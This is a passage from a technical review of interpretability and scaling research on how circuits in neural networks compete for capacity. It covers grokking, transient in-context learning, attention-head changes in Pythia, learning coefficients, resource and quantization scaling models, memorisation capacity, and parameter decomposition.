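Circles whose signals grew faster, or shrank more slowly, in the first few steps also survived more often. A simple classifier that used both the initial signal and this early change predicted which circles would survive with 83.8% accuracy. If three to five of the 29 circles survive, always guessing that a circle will die is right 83–90% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy means little unless the researchers balanced the two groups.

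More circles survived as Ding and colleagues widened the embedding from 16 to 128 dimensions. They interpret dimensions as the resource that the circles compete for. However, a circle needs only two dimensions, so all 29 would fit into 58 of the 128 without overlapping. All the circles did survive when the researchers switched off weight decay, although the network failed to generalise. As they increased weight decay, the number of survivors gradually fell. At this width, the scarce resource seems to be the total size of the weights, or perhaps the neurons that read the embedding, rather than room in the embedding.

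Widening the embedding also gives the first hidden layer more weights and makes the signals more equal at the start of training. In a random embedding with *d* dimensions, the signals typically differ from their average by about 1/√*d*, which is 25% for 16 dimensions and 9% for 128. If an early lead decides which circles survive, more equal signals might let more of them survive, even if dimensions were never scarce.

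The circles also work together. When the researchers kept only one circle of a trained network, it could not do the task. With two circles the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. The researchers also removed circles before training. When they left only the strongest of the circles that normally survive, other circles grew back and the network ended with four. A network that started with the two strongest survivors did well with just those two, but networks that started with two random circles ended with at least three.

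To describe these interactions, Ding and colleagues turned to the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. In those equations, the effect of one species on another depends on the product of their numbers. With 29 circles, equations of this kind have more than 13,000 adjustable coefficients. They fitted the data almost perfectly but became unstable when the researchers used them to predict a whole training run. A linear version worked better:

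d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the signal of circle *i*. If *a*ᵢⱼ is negative, a stronger circle *j* goes with slower growth in circle *i*, as in competition. If it is positive, the two seem to cooperate. The model still has 870 coefficients, but a fit that set most of them to zero also followed the signals reasonably well. Some pairs of circles appeared to compete and others to cooperate.

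The equations summarise how the signals move together, which is weaker evidence than the experiments that changed a signal directly. Two circles could appear to compete only because weight decay shrinks one while the data strengthens the other. The fit covers only the first 1,000 steps, after which weight decay accounts for most of the change. In the linear version, unlike in ecology, the effect of *j* on *i* stays the same even when circle *i* has nearly vanished. This is the most direct experiment on competition for dimensions, and it clearly shows that the circles compete, but it doesn't show that they compete for dimensions.

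### Grokking as a change of circuit

Networks that learn modular addition can also show grokking. They first get every training example right but fail on new ones, and then, long afterwards, suddenly start to generalise. The circuit that generalises combines sines and cosines of the two inputs. Varma and colleagues argue that it replaces a circuit that memorised the examples, as in their two-circuit model.

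The explanation depends on which circuit is more efficient, meaning which one reaches the same logit with smaller parameters. That should depend on the amount of data, because memorising another example takes more weight, while a general rule covers it without any more. To check this, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and compared them with networks that relied almost entirely on the general circuit. With more training examples, the memorising networks needed larger parameters to reach the same logit. The general ones did not, although their efficiency varied a good deal from run to run.

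There should therefore be a critical amount of data at which the two circuits are equally efficient. From this, Varma and colleagues predicted that if a network has already generalised and training continues on too small a subset of the same data, memorisation should take over again. Nobody had reported this effect before. In their experiments, test accuracy dropped sharply, often to almost zero, once the subset was small enough. For most tasks, the strength of the weight decay did not affect the subset size at which the drop occurred. The theory predicts this too, because stronger weight decay penalises both circuits more without changing which is more efficient.

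They also looked for runs in which neither circuit won outright. Of 200 runs trained on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 possible sums, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, such as 83%. In other experiments, the balance between the two circuits shifted smoothly as the amount of data changed. Real networks therefore look more like the case in which circuits share capacity than the one in which a single circuit takes it all, even though a transformer has several layers of weights and might be expected to have a κ above 2.

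Training history also affects which circuits a network keeps, because an established circuit can apparently persist in conditions where it would not have formed. Networks trained from scratch reached a test accuracy of about 70% with roughly 2,000 examples. Networks that had already learned the general circuit kept the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000.

Varma and colleagues point out two gaps in their theory. Grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, so something else must favour the general circuit in those cases. Their model also penalises only parameter size, which leaves out the limited width of the residual stream and interference between circuits. They warn that efficiency is harder to define in a language model, where no single circuit gets every answer right.

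### In-context learning that appears and fades

In-context learning is the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. Induction heads are one mechanism behind it. In 2023, Aaditya Singh and others found that this ability can emerge during training and later disappear, while the model keeps doing well on its training data. Varma and colleagues report that in-context learning faded without weight decay but stayed strong with weight decay. They attribute this to the efficiency of a general rule.

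Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked for the circuits that make in-context learning appear and then fade during training. They trained a transformer with two attention layers to label handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each prompt showed two labelled characters and then a third to be labelled, which always belonged to the same class as one of the first two. The model could solve this by in-context learning, which means finding the matching character and copying its label. It could also memorise which label goes with each class, because the labels stayed the same throughout training. The trained model used what it had memorised to choose between the two labels in the prompt, so it still needed the right label to appear there. The researchers had expected the memorising strategy to ignore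 the prompt.

To see which strategy the model was using, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the prompt, so that in-context learning would give one answer and the memorised pairing the other. Early in training, the model followed the prompt. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and after that the model followed the memorised pairings.

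The two strategies use the same second layer. When the researchers replaced the second layer in earlier versions of the model with the one from the end of training, the versions behaved almost as before, except for those from the very start. The switch came from the first layer, whose heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one, so the same induction heads became part of a different circuit.

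This sharing helps to explain why in-context learning emerged at all. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the same kind of network got stuck for a long time. It learned quickly once the researchers gave it the second layer from a network that had settled on memorised pairings. Layers from a network that had never been able to use in-context learning also worked, but only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. So a rival circuit can supply one half of a mechanism when neither half is useful alone. But once the memorised pairings had fully formed, in-context learning never emerged.

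Singh and colleagues capture this in a small model with the loss

(*E*₁ + μ) · *E*₂ + α · (overlap)

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the errors of in-context learning and of the memorised pairings. The two mechanisms have two parts in common and one part each of their own, and the overlap term penalises having both of the separate parts at once. The memorised pairings learn more slowly because their separate part has 160 numbers to learn instead of 20. The push to reduce *E*₂ is proportional to *E*₁ + μ, so it weakens as in-context learning improves but never falls below μ. The slow mechanism therefore keeps improving, and the overlap term eventually removes the fast one.

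The fast mechanism should last if μ is zero. Singh and colleagues reasoned that in-context learning did slightly worse in the long run because it had to match two different drawings of the same character. When they made the matching drawing identical to the one to be labelled, in-context learning persisted. In-context learning also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer model, although fading takes much longer at that size.

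*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) tracks four competing algorithms in two-layer transformers. The transformers learned to continue sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. A model can work out the chain's rules from the sequence it is given, or it can find the memorised chain that fits the sequence best. It can do either by counting single symbols or pairs of neighbouring symbols, which gives the four algorithms. At each stage of training, a weighted average of these algorithms reproduced the model's predictions almost exactly.

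With 64 chains, the model switched from counting single symbols to counting pairs, which also works on chains it has never seen. After about 1,000 steps, it slowly came to rely mainly on memorised chains because they predicted the training sequences better. Performance on new chains got worse while the training loss kept falling smoothly. The researchers could predict this decline from weights fitted only to familiar chains.

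When the model was made four times wider, pair counting, the general algorithm, appeared only if the training data contained at least 1,024 chains, 16 times as many as before. Park and colleagues suggest that a bigger model memorises the chains faster. Extra capacity can therefore help one circuit more than its rival, and a circuit may be displaced even in a model that has more room for it. However, the fitted weights describe the model's output, not how much of the network each algorithm uses. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) attributes similar switches to a trade-off between how well a strategy explains the data and how complex it is, an idea similar to circuit efficiency.

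### Language models: new heads, same algorithm

In language models, the attention heads in a circuit can change without any loss of ability. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced circuits for four simple tasks, including indirect object identification, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's developers released 154 versions of each model, saved at different points in its training on 300 billion tokens. Once a model had learned a task, its performance on that task rarely fell much.

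The heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which continued series such as days of the week, stopped doing so late in training, just as a head in the last layer began to. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may help keep performance steady through such changes, but they do not identify the mechanism.

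To check whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers tested each link in the indirect-object circuit. For example, they compared the effect of ablating the inhibition heads' input to the name movers with the effect of ablating everything the name movers receive from earlier heads. The inhibition heads accounted for a large share of the effect throughout training, as did the other groups in the circuit. No link changed dramatically when individual heads swapped roles. At each point the researchers looked for heads that fitted the known roles, so the search would have favoured the known algorithm. Those heads could still have explained little of the model's behaviour, but they generally explained more than half.

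Larger models tended to have larger circuits and to keep the same components for longer. Within one model, the number of components in a circuit sometimes stayed steady during training and sometimes fluctuated considerably, with no clear pattern across tasks or model sizes. Tigges and colleagues defined a circuit as the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserved 80% of performance. Such searches can find quite different circuits for the same mechanism, so some of the fluctuation may come from the method. Even a real change in the number of heads wouldn't show that the circuit was using more or less capacity, because a head can perform several functions.

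### How many parameters a head really uses

The local learning coefficient is meant to count only the parameters that affect a model's behaviour. It comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. The coefficient is defined using the volume of weight settings near a trained model's whose loss is higher than the model's by less than a small amount ε. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the coefficient. If the loss rises like a parabola in *d* independent directions and stays flat in all others, λ is *d*/2.

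Suppose a model has two parameters, *u* and *v*, and its loss is (*u* + *v*)². Raising *u* and lowering *v* by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the settings with loss below ε form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. The coefficient is the exponent of ε, 1/2, and the model has one effective parameter instead of two. A direction in which the loss rises more slowly, as *u*⁴, adds only 1/4 to the coefficient.

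In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) adapted the local learning coefficient to single attention heads by holding the rest of the model fixed. To estimate it, they randomly sample weights for the head near their trained values, favouring those with low loss, and measure how much higher the loss is on average than at the trained values. They can also measure the loss on a particular kind of text to see how much of the head's complexity relates to that text.

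In a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, the coefficients of the heads followed similar paths early in training. Later they separated, and heads with the same function had similar curves. In the second layer, induction heads and other heads that carry out simple rules ended with low coefficients, while heads that had memorised many short word patterns ended with high ones. A head can therefore be important while using few effective parameters.

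The method also detected a change in the role of some first-layer heads. At first, heads in both layers memorised simple patterns on their own. Later, some first-layer heads became less sensitive to simple patterns and began passing information to second-layer heads, which were learning more complex ones, such as matching nested brackets. Ablation and path patching supported this account. It fits Bloom's prediction that early-layer circuits would survive mainly by supplying later ones, although two layers are too few to test the prediction properly.

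Wang and colleagues caution that the estimates assume the model has reached a local minimum, which is unlikely in the middle of training, and they trust the ranking of the heads more than the estimated values. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found a further problem in a larger model, Pythia-1B. The usual sampling method moved weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the trained model.

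Ji and colleagues therefore kept their samples within a region where the predictions stayed almost the same. They examined all 144 heads and MLP layers at 154 points in training, using a bracket-matching task for which they had already found a circuit of 26 components. One of their measures was the overall steepness of the loss around a component's weights. Changes in steepness tended to accompany changes in the effect of ablating the component, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. But this correlation mostly reflected a trend shared by the whole model, since the median component's ablation effect predicted the changes in a component's steepness almost as well as that component's own ablation effect did.

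A count of the directions in which the loss was steep comes closer to the idea of effective parameters. Changes in this count had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in ablation effect for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues conclude that a circuit component becomes more important mainly by strengthening directions that already matter, rather than by adding new ones. The count also depends heavily on how steep a direction must be to be included, and there is no natural threshold. Lowering the threshold by a factor of 100 raised the count roughly 16-fold.

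Susceptibilities answer a different question, which is what data a component responds to. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) defines the susceptibility of component *C* to a token *y* after a text *x* as

−Cov(φ_C, ℓ − *L*)

The covariance is taken over settings of the weights near the trained ones. φ_C measures the behaviour of the component, ℓ is the loss on that one prediction and *L* is the loss on all the data. The result indicates how the component would respond if the data contained slightly more cases of *y* after *x*. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) computes 16 of these numbers, one for each head, for every prediction of a model with 3 million parameters. Earlier work on a model of this size used such numbers to link repeated patterns in the text to the induction circuit. The numbers could help show which circuits respond to the same data, but they don't measure how much capacity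 a circuit has.

### Bloom's "inflation"

Small networks provide the clearest support for Bloom's prediction that some circuits would stop being worth the capacity they use. In grokking, a memorising circuit that once gave the right answers shrinks while the total loss, including weight decay, continues to fall. In experiments by Singh and colleagues and by Park and colleagues, a useful in-context strategy fades as the model improves at its training task. The fading circles in modular addition are weaker evidence, because most of them shrink from the beginning and may never have been useful.

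The evidence from language models mainly shows attention heads changing function during training. Tigges and colleagues found that when some heads lost their functions, other heads continued the same algorithm. The first-layer heads studied by Wang and colleagues lost some of the simple patterns they had learned, but many of these patterns moved to the second layer, and the first-layer heads took on other functions.

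Even the clear cases don't quite match the prediction, because in each one the circuit was replaced by another that did the same task. Bloom's comparison with inflation suggests that a circuit could also lose its place because circuits for other tasks had become better uses of the same capacity, as can happen to features in the allocation theory. None of these experiments shows a circuit shrinking for that reason. One way to test for it would be to train a small model on one task, then add unrelated tasks while continuing to train on the first. If the first circuit shrank in a narrow model but not in a wide one, and no other circuit took over its task, that would be inflation in Bloom's sense.

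Nobody appears to have measured how much a circuit reduces the loss per unit of capacity over the course of training. Ji and colleagues come closest, since they measure an ablation effect and count steep directions for every component throughout training. But their ablation effect measures how much the predictions change, whether for better or worse, and they report how the two quantities move together, not their ratio. The ratio would also depend on the cut-off for counting a direction as steep, so a fair comparison over time would need to give similar results across a range of cut-offs.

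## How data and model size set each skill's share of the weights

A circuit can fail to form even when no other circuit does its job, because the weights it needs would lower the loss more if they served other tasks. Which skills get weights should then depend on how often each task comes up in the training data and on how large the model is. Two theories of why larger models do better disagree about how size affects this division. In one, every skill gets some of the network's weights, and these amounts all grow together as the model gets larger. In the other, each skill takes a fixed amount of capacity, so a larger model has room for more skills.

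### Shares that grow together

Song, Liu and colleagues proposed the first theory in *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024). They measure a subtask's resources by the number of neurons allocated to it. In their simplest experiment, they trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons to compute *x*² and counted a neuron as allocated if its activity varied noticeably between inputs. A penalty on the weights kept the other neurons switched off.

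Multiplying the task's part of the loss by larger factors, from 1 to 512, while leaving the penalty unchanged made the network use more neurons. Its error fell roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of allocated neurons. Most of the other simple functions tested gave the same pattern, sometimes after a steeper fall at the start. The reason is unclear. Averaging many independent copies of a circuit would produce a 1/*N* law, but the copies in these networks made almost perfectly correlated errors, which averaging can't remove.

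Song and colleagues then gave the network two tasks in parallel, squaring *x*₁ and squaring *x*₂, with three times as much weight on the first. Each active neuron served only one task, and the first task had about 2.4 times as many neurons as the second over a wide range of the factor. From this, they conjectured that when a network becomes wider, every subtask's allocation grows in the same proportion.

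The best division of neurons would give a constant ratio. If the two errors are *a*/*N*₁ and *b*/*N*₂, their sum for any fixed total number of neurons is lowest when *N*₁/*N*₂ = √(*a*/*b*). With three times the weight on the first task, that ratio is √3, or about 1.7. So the theory explains why the ratio stayed constant better than it explains the ratio's value. The experiment also kept the network at 1,000 neurons in every run, far more than the tasks needed, so the tasks hardly competed for them.

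For tasks in series, a network with four hidden layers of 30 neurons computed the distance √((*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*x*₃ − *x*₄)²). Neurons in the third layer tracked the sum of squares, which suggests that the last layer took the square root. As the factor rose, the number of active neurons increased in every layer. The error at first fell faster than 1/*N*, perhaps because the newly active neurons did new things. It then fell as 1/*N* once most of them duplicated existing neurons.

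If each subtask's error is inversely proportional to the number of neurons allocated to it, doubling every allocation halves the total loss. To apply this to language models, Song and colleagues assume that the allocated neurons and the depth both grow in proportion to width. The number of parameters *P* then grows as the cube of the width, so the loss should fall as *P*^(−1/3). The published exponent for DeepMind's Chinchilla models is 0.34, though Song and colleagues allow that the match could be a coincidence. The derivation also requires that the extra layers do nothing to reduce the loss, whereas Liu and Gore's later fit to the Pythia models has a separate term that falls with depth.

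### Skills learned whole

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the second theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that prediction depends on many indivisible skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, which a network either has or lacks. A well-trained network learns the most frequently used quanta first, so if each takes *C* parameters, a network with *P* parameters has only the *P*/*C* most frequently used.

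Suppose the *k*-th quantum is useful with probability proportional to 1/*k*^(α + 1). Once a model has learned the first *n* quanta, the total probability of needing a missing one is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α. The part of the loss that a larger model can remove therefore falls as *P*^(−α). This exponent comes from the data, while the exponent in the resource model comes from how a circuit's error falls as the circuit grows.

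Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed such a power law. Each subtask required the network to classify whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. As they widened the network from 10 to 500 neurons, it learned more subtasks, roughly from most to least frequent. The error on any one subtask dropped sharply at a certain network size, but the average error across all subtasks fell smoothly.

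The evidence from language models is weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at a single model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta, though the resource model also predicts gradual improvement. To look for quanta, they grouped 10,000 tokens by how similar their gradients were in the smallest model. If each group is one quantum, group sizes should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.08. They measured 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

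Michaud and colleagues say that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything is discrete. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that quanta found in this way often don't correspond to interpretable skills, and that the theory usually treats quanta as independent. Leaving out the dependencies between them is a serious omission, because the value of an intermediate skill depends on whether the network also has the skills that use it.

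### What happens when the width doubles

Suppose a network has one hidden layer of 100 neurons and four skills, which are needed in 16, 9, 4 and 1 of every 30 cases. If each skill's error is inversely proportional to its number of neurons, average error is lowest when the neurons are divided in proportion to the square roots of these frequencies, which gives the skills 40, 30, 20 and 10 neurons. For the quantization model, suppose instead that each skill takes 50 neurons.

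| Skill | Uses in 30 cases | Resource model, 100 → 200 neurons | Quantization model, 100 → 200 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 40 → 80 | 50 → 50 |
| B | 9 | 30 → 60 | 50 → 50 |
| C | 4 | 20 → 40 | 0 → 50 |
| D | 1 | 10 → 20 | 0 → 50 |

In the resource model, the network has all four skills from the start, and its error on each one halves. In the quantization model, it gets no better at A and B but goes from complete failure to success on C and D.

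*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks of different widths on modular addition and found that the circuit grew with the network, but less than proportionally. As the width grew 64-fold, from 32 to 2,048 neurons, the estimated number of neurons the circuit effectively used grew 11-fold, from 30 to 332. With a different learning rule, the circuit spread over 2,046 of the 2,048 neurons. Test accuracy was at least 96% in all cases, so a circuit's size evidently depends on how the network learns as well as on what the task requires. These networks learned only one task, so the result doesn't show how several skills would divide the extra neurons.

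Larger networks may well both make existing features cleaner and add new ones, as happens in the allocation model that Dravid and colleagues used for Rosetta neurons. The structure of the data might matter too. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* describes a theory in which a data set consists either of separate clusters, which a network learns one by one, or of one dominant continuous structure, which it approximates more and more closely.

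### How much a model can memorise

Facts are easier to count than skills. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of invented people. They chose each person's birth date, university, employer and other details at random, so a model could learn them only by memorising them. Each person's details, excluding the name, contained 47.6 bits of information.

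They calculated how much a model had stored from its loss on the factual words alone. If a person's details could take *S* equally likely combinations and the model's total loss on them is ℓ nats, it has stored

log₂*S* − ℓ/ln 2

bits about that person. A similar term covers the names. When every fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit. At 2 bits, a million people, whose names add about 7 bits each, would take up some 27 million parameters.

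Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure with random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They took the total number of bits in the strings and subtracted the number needed to encode them with the trained model's help. As they repeated this with larger data sets, the difference levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 complete strings. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits were not used for storage.

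The figure depends on the set-up. In a similar test in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), transformers that memorised random labels stored about 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits per parameter for a small set of weights added to a trained language model. All these figures measure what training stored, which may be less than the weights could hold. They also measure only total storage, not which circuits use it.

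When a full model is trained on more random strings, it can only store less about each one, but ordinary text has patterns that it can use instead. When Morris and colleagues trained models on larger and larger samples of web text, the models at first memorised more about the particular passages. Once the data exceeded the models' capacity, memorisation declined and predictions on new text began to improve. Morris and colleagues call this grokking, although it happens as the data set grows rather than late in a single training run. One explanation they mention is that a full model has to reuse the same information for many passages, which leads it to learn general rules.

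### When a rare source gets nothing

In these experiments, the models trained only on useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried a mixture in which seven-eighths of the tokens were junk, describing people drawn from a pool of 100 million other invented people. With 100 appearances of each useful fact, the models stored one-twentieth as much useful information as they did without the junk. The junk seems to have slowed the learning of useful facts. It can't have crowded them out by filling the weights, because the models had learned almost nothing about the junk people, most of whom never appeared even once. With 1,000 appearances of each useful fact, most of the deficit disappeared. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm.

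Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies with ordinary web text and found sharp thresholds for learning the biographies. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% of the training text or less, and began to improve steadily above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, given 1.28 million biographies, went from learning almost none at 30% to about 80% at 40%. With the mixture fixed, there was also a threshold in model size, below which models learned almost nothing about the biographies and slightly above which they learned most of them.

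More training barely helped below the threshold. With a 20% share, the 70-million-parameter model had still learned almost none of the biographical details after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. The model should have had enough room. If the details were about as varied as those in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, storing all 320,000 biographies would take roughly 9 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter.

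To explain this, Gu and colleagues compare a trained model to someone packing a knapsack with whatever is worth most for its size. Each data source has a marginal value, the counterpart of a feature's marginal return, with capacity counted in bits. For random facts that are all equally common, every bit is worth the same until the model has stored them all. For web text, the first bits are worth a lot and later ones progressively less.

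Suppose, with invented numbers, that each bit used to store a set of facts lowers the loss by 0.125, and that a bit used on web text lowers it by 1,000/*M*^1.5 when the model already uses *M* bits for web text. At *M* = 100, another bit of web text lowers the loss by 1, so the next bit goes to web text. Every bit goes there until *M* = 400, when the reduction has fallen to 0.125. If the facts take 50 bits in total, the next 50 bits go to them, and all later bits go to web text. A model with 390 bits therefore stores none of the facts, and one with 450 stores them all. If the facts were half as common, the threshold would rise from 400 bits to 635.

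This is the rule of equal marginal returns when one side's returns are constant, which makes the division all-or-nothing. In general, if the loss on web text falls with model size *M* as *M*^(−α), a fact has to be more common than a threshold frequency proportional to 1/*M*^(α + 1) to be learned. Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies of widely varying frequency. The fall in web-text loss gave α = 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. They measured 1.152, which means that a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models likewise answered questions about less popular Wikipedia subjects, though the exponent varied between families.

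The theory also implies that deleting some facts can help a model learn more, because the remaining facts then appear more often in the same amount of text. In a run with 1.28 million biographies, a 410-million-parameter model learned about 40% of them when Gu and colleagues kept a random 56%, but almost none when they kept 62.5%.

### Locating the skills as well

Performance shows whether a model has learned a skill, but not how much of the network the skill uses. If a model has learned no biographies, circuits for recalling them presumably take up no capacity. If it has learned most of them, the bits per parameter measure how much information it has stored, but the circuits that retrieve that information could use a few layers or all of them, and could share most of their weights with other circuits. Allen-Zhu and Li report that removing the last of a model's *L* layers could destroy much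 more than 1/*L* of its stored knowledge, which suggests that the layers don't each hold a separate portion of the facts.

Other studies have located skills without varying the data. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that 60.3% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B belonged to circuits for particular digit positions in addition. Llama must also use those layers for its other tasks, so these neurons can't all be exclusive to addition. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) ablated each neuron in a network trained on a more complex version of the parity tasks and recorded the effect on each subtask. The skills didn't divide neatly into separate groups of neurons.

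*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to combining the two approaches. It begins with a toy network that must handle several tasks through *N* shared directions. Each task has its own useful directions, which vary in importance. A direction's utility is its importance multiplied by how often its task occurs, and the best network keeps the *N* directions with the highest utility.

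Suppose that one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and that the directions of each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. A network with four directions gives all of them to the common task. A network with eight gives seven to the common task and one to the rare task. In very wide networks, the ratio of common-task to rare-task directions approaches √19, or about 4.4. Huang and colleagues' rule therefore seems to reconcile the quantization and resource models, though they don't draw this comparison. A rare skill gets no directions in a narrow network, as in the quantization model, while in a wide network its number of directions grows in proportion to those of other skills, as in the resource model.

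Huang and colleagues also found that small networks keep losing what they learn about rare tasks. They withheld a rare task for many steps and then presented a larger batch of it, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned a little of the task each time but lost it as training on the common tasks resumed, while wide networks retained enough between batches to build on.

The researchers then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, adding a few examples of two tasks that the text would not contain. The tasks were modular addition and comparing two arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions of these tasks. The researchers identified features that the successful models used, such as a single direction in the residual stream that encodes the hidden order, and looked for them in the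 other models. The features were more fully present in larger models and in models that had seen more examples.

Another measurement for the comparison task covered the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients. In the model with 20 million parameters, the updates from ordinary text had an average cosine similarity of about 0.10 with the direction that would improve the task, though the similarity varied widely from batch to batch. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the average was almost exactly zero. Part of this difference may arise because random directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions, but the overlap can disturb a rare skill whatever its cause.

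This could also explain the thresholds that Gu and colleagues found. A small model might fail to learn a biography because training on web text erases it between appearances, and deleting other biographies would help by shortening the gaps. The marginal-value argument depends only on how often a fact appears overall. But when Huang and colleagues gave a language model the same total number of comparison examples in larger, less frequent batches, it learned the task less well, so gaps matter in at least some cases. Repeating the experiment with biographies near the threshold would show how much of the threshold effect comes from forgetting.

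Even this study doesn't count how many neurons or weights each task uses. It shows that a task's features are present and examines selected neurons. To test the resource and quantization models directly, one could train networks of several widths on the same mixture of tasks, ablate each neuron, and record which tasks get worse. The results would favour the quantization model if the skills that a narrow network already has kept the same number of neurons as width grew, and the resource model if their allocations all grew by the same factor.

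## Attempts to account for a whole model

Researchers need a list of a model's mechanisms before they can measure how much of the model each skill uses. Some try to build this list by splitting a trained model's weights into simpler parts. Others train a new model with very few connections, which makes its circuits easier to separate.

### Splitting the weights

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders break up a model's activity, so the features they find don't correspond to any definite share of its weights. Parameter decomposition breaks up the weights instead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits it into parts that add up to the original. The method aims to use as few parts as possible for each input and to keep each part simple. A part can involve many neurons or attention heads, so a mechanism doesn't have to match a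 single component of the network's architecture.

This first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used gradients to estimate how important each part was for an input. It then kept the top few and trained them to reproduce the network's output on their own. But every part was as large as the whole network, so the method took a lot of compute. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) builds the parts out of rank-one matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. It also replaces the gradient estimates with a more direct test, which weakens parts at random and checks whether the output changes. This version was less sensitive to its settings, but the experiments were still mostly on toy models.

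Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took apart a complete, though small, language model. They call their method, which comes from the interpretability company Goodfire, adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where part *c* reads along *v*_c and writes along *u*_c. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows, which leaves room for circuits in superposition. The remainder, Δ, holds whatever the parts miss.

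### How VPD decides what an input uses

A second network predicts each part's causal importance, *g*, at every token. If *g* is 0, weakening or removing the part should leave the output unchanged, and if *g* is 1, the part has to stay as it is. During training, VPD multiplies each part by a number between *g* and 1, and the model's predictions should stay the same for every combination of these numbers. Testing every combination would take too long, so VPD tries random ones and also searches for the most damaging ones.

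Removing all the unimportant parts at once would be a much weaker test. Suppose one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so the weaker test would count neither as used. But removing only one shifts the logit by 3, so VPD must count both as used. The stricter test also rules out decompositions that have a separate part for every training input and reveal nothing about the model.

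The training loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

- the change in the model's predictions under the most damaging combinations found
- the change under random combinations
- the sum of *g*^*p* over all parts, averaged over tokens, where *p* is a positive constant
- the sum of *g*^*p* · log₂(1 + *n*), averaged in the same way, where *n* is the part's total *g*^*p* in the batch
- the size of Δ.

The fourth term is included because a rank-one part can still contain several circuits. In Gibson's ping-pong construction, 64 circuits fit into layers 21 neurons wide, and the weights of each group of eight circuits add up to a rank-one matrix. The third term alone does not favor separating them. But if a part with an importance of 1 comes up 80 times in a batch, the fourth term is 80 × log₂ 81, or about 507, before averaging. If eight parts come up ten times each instead, their total is only 80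 × log₂ 11, or about 277. Bushnaq and colleagues added this term after finding parts that seemed to be involved in two unrelated computations, and they are not confident that it is the best choice.

### The parts of a small language model

The model has four layers, a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. VPD could split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into as many as 38,912 parts, but only 9,972 had more than negligible average importance, and 205 were used on a typical token.

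| Layer | Parts in use | Average used per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |

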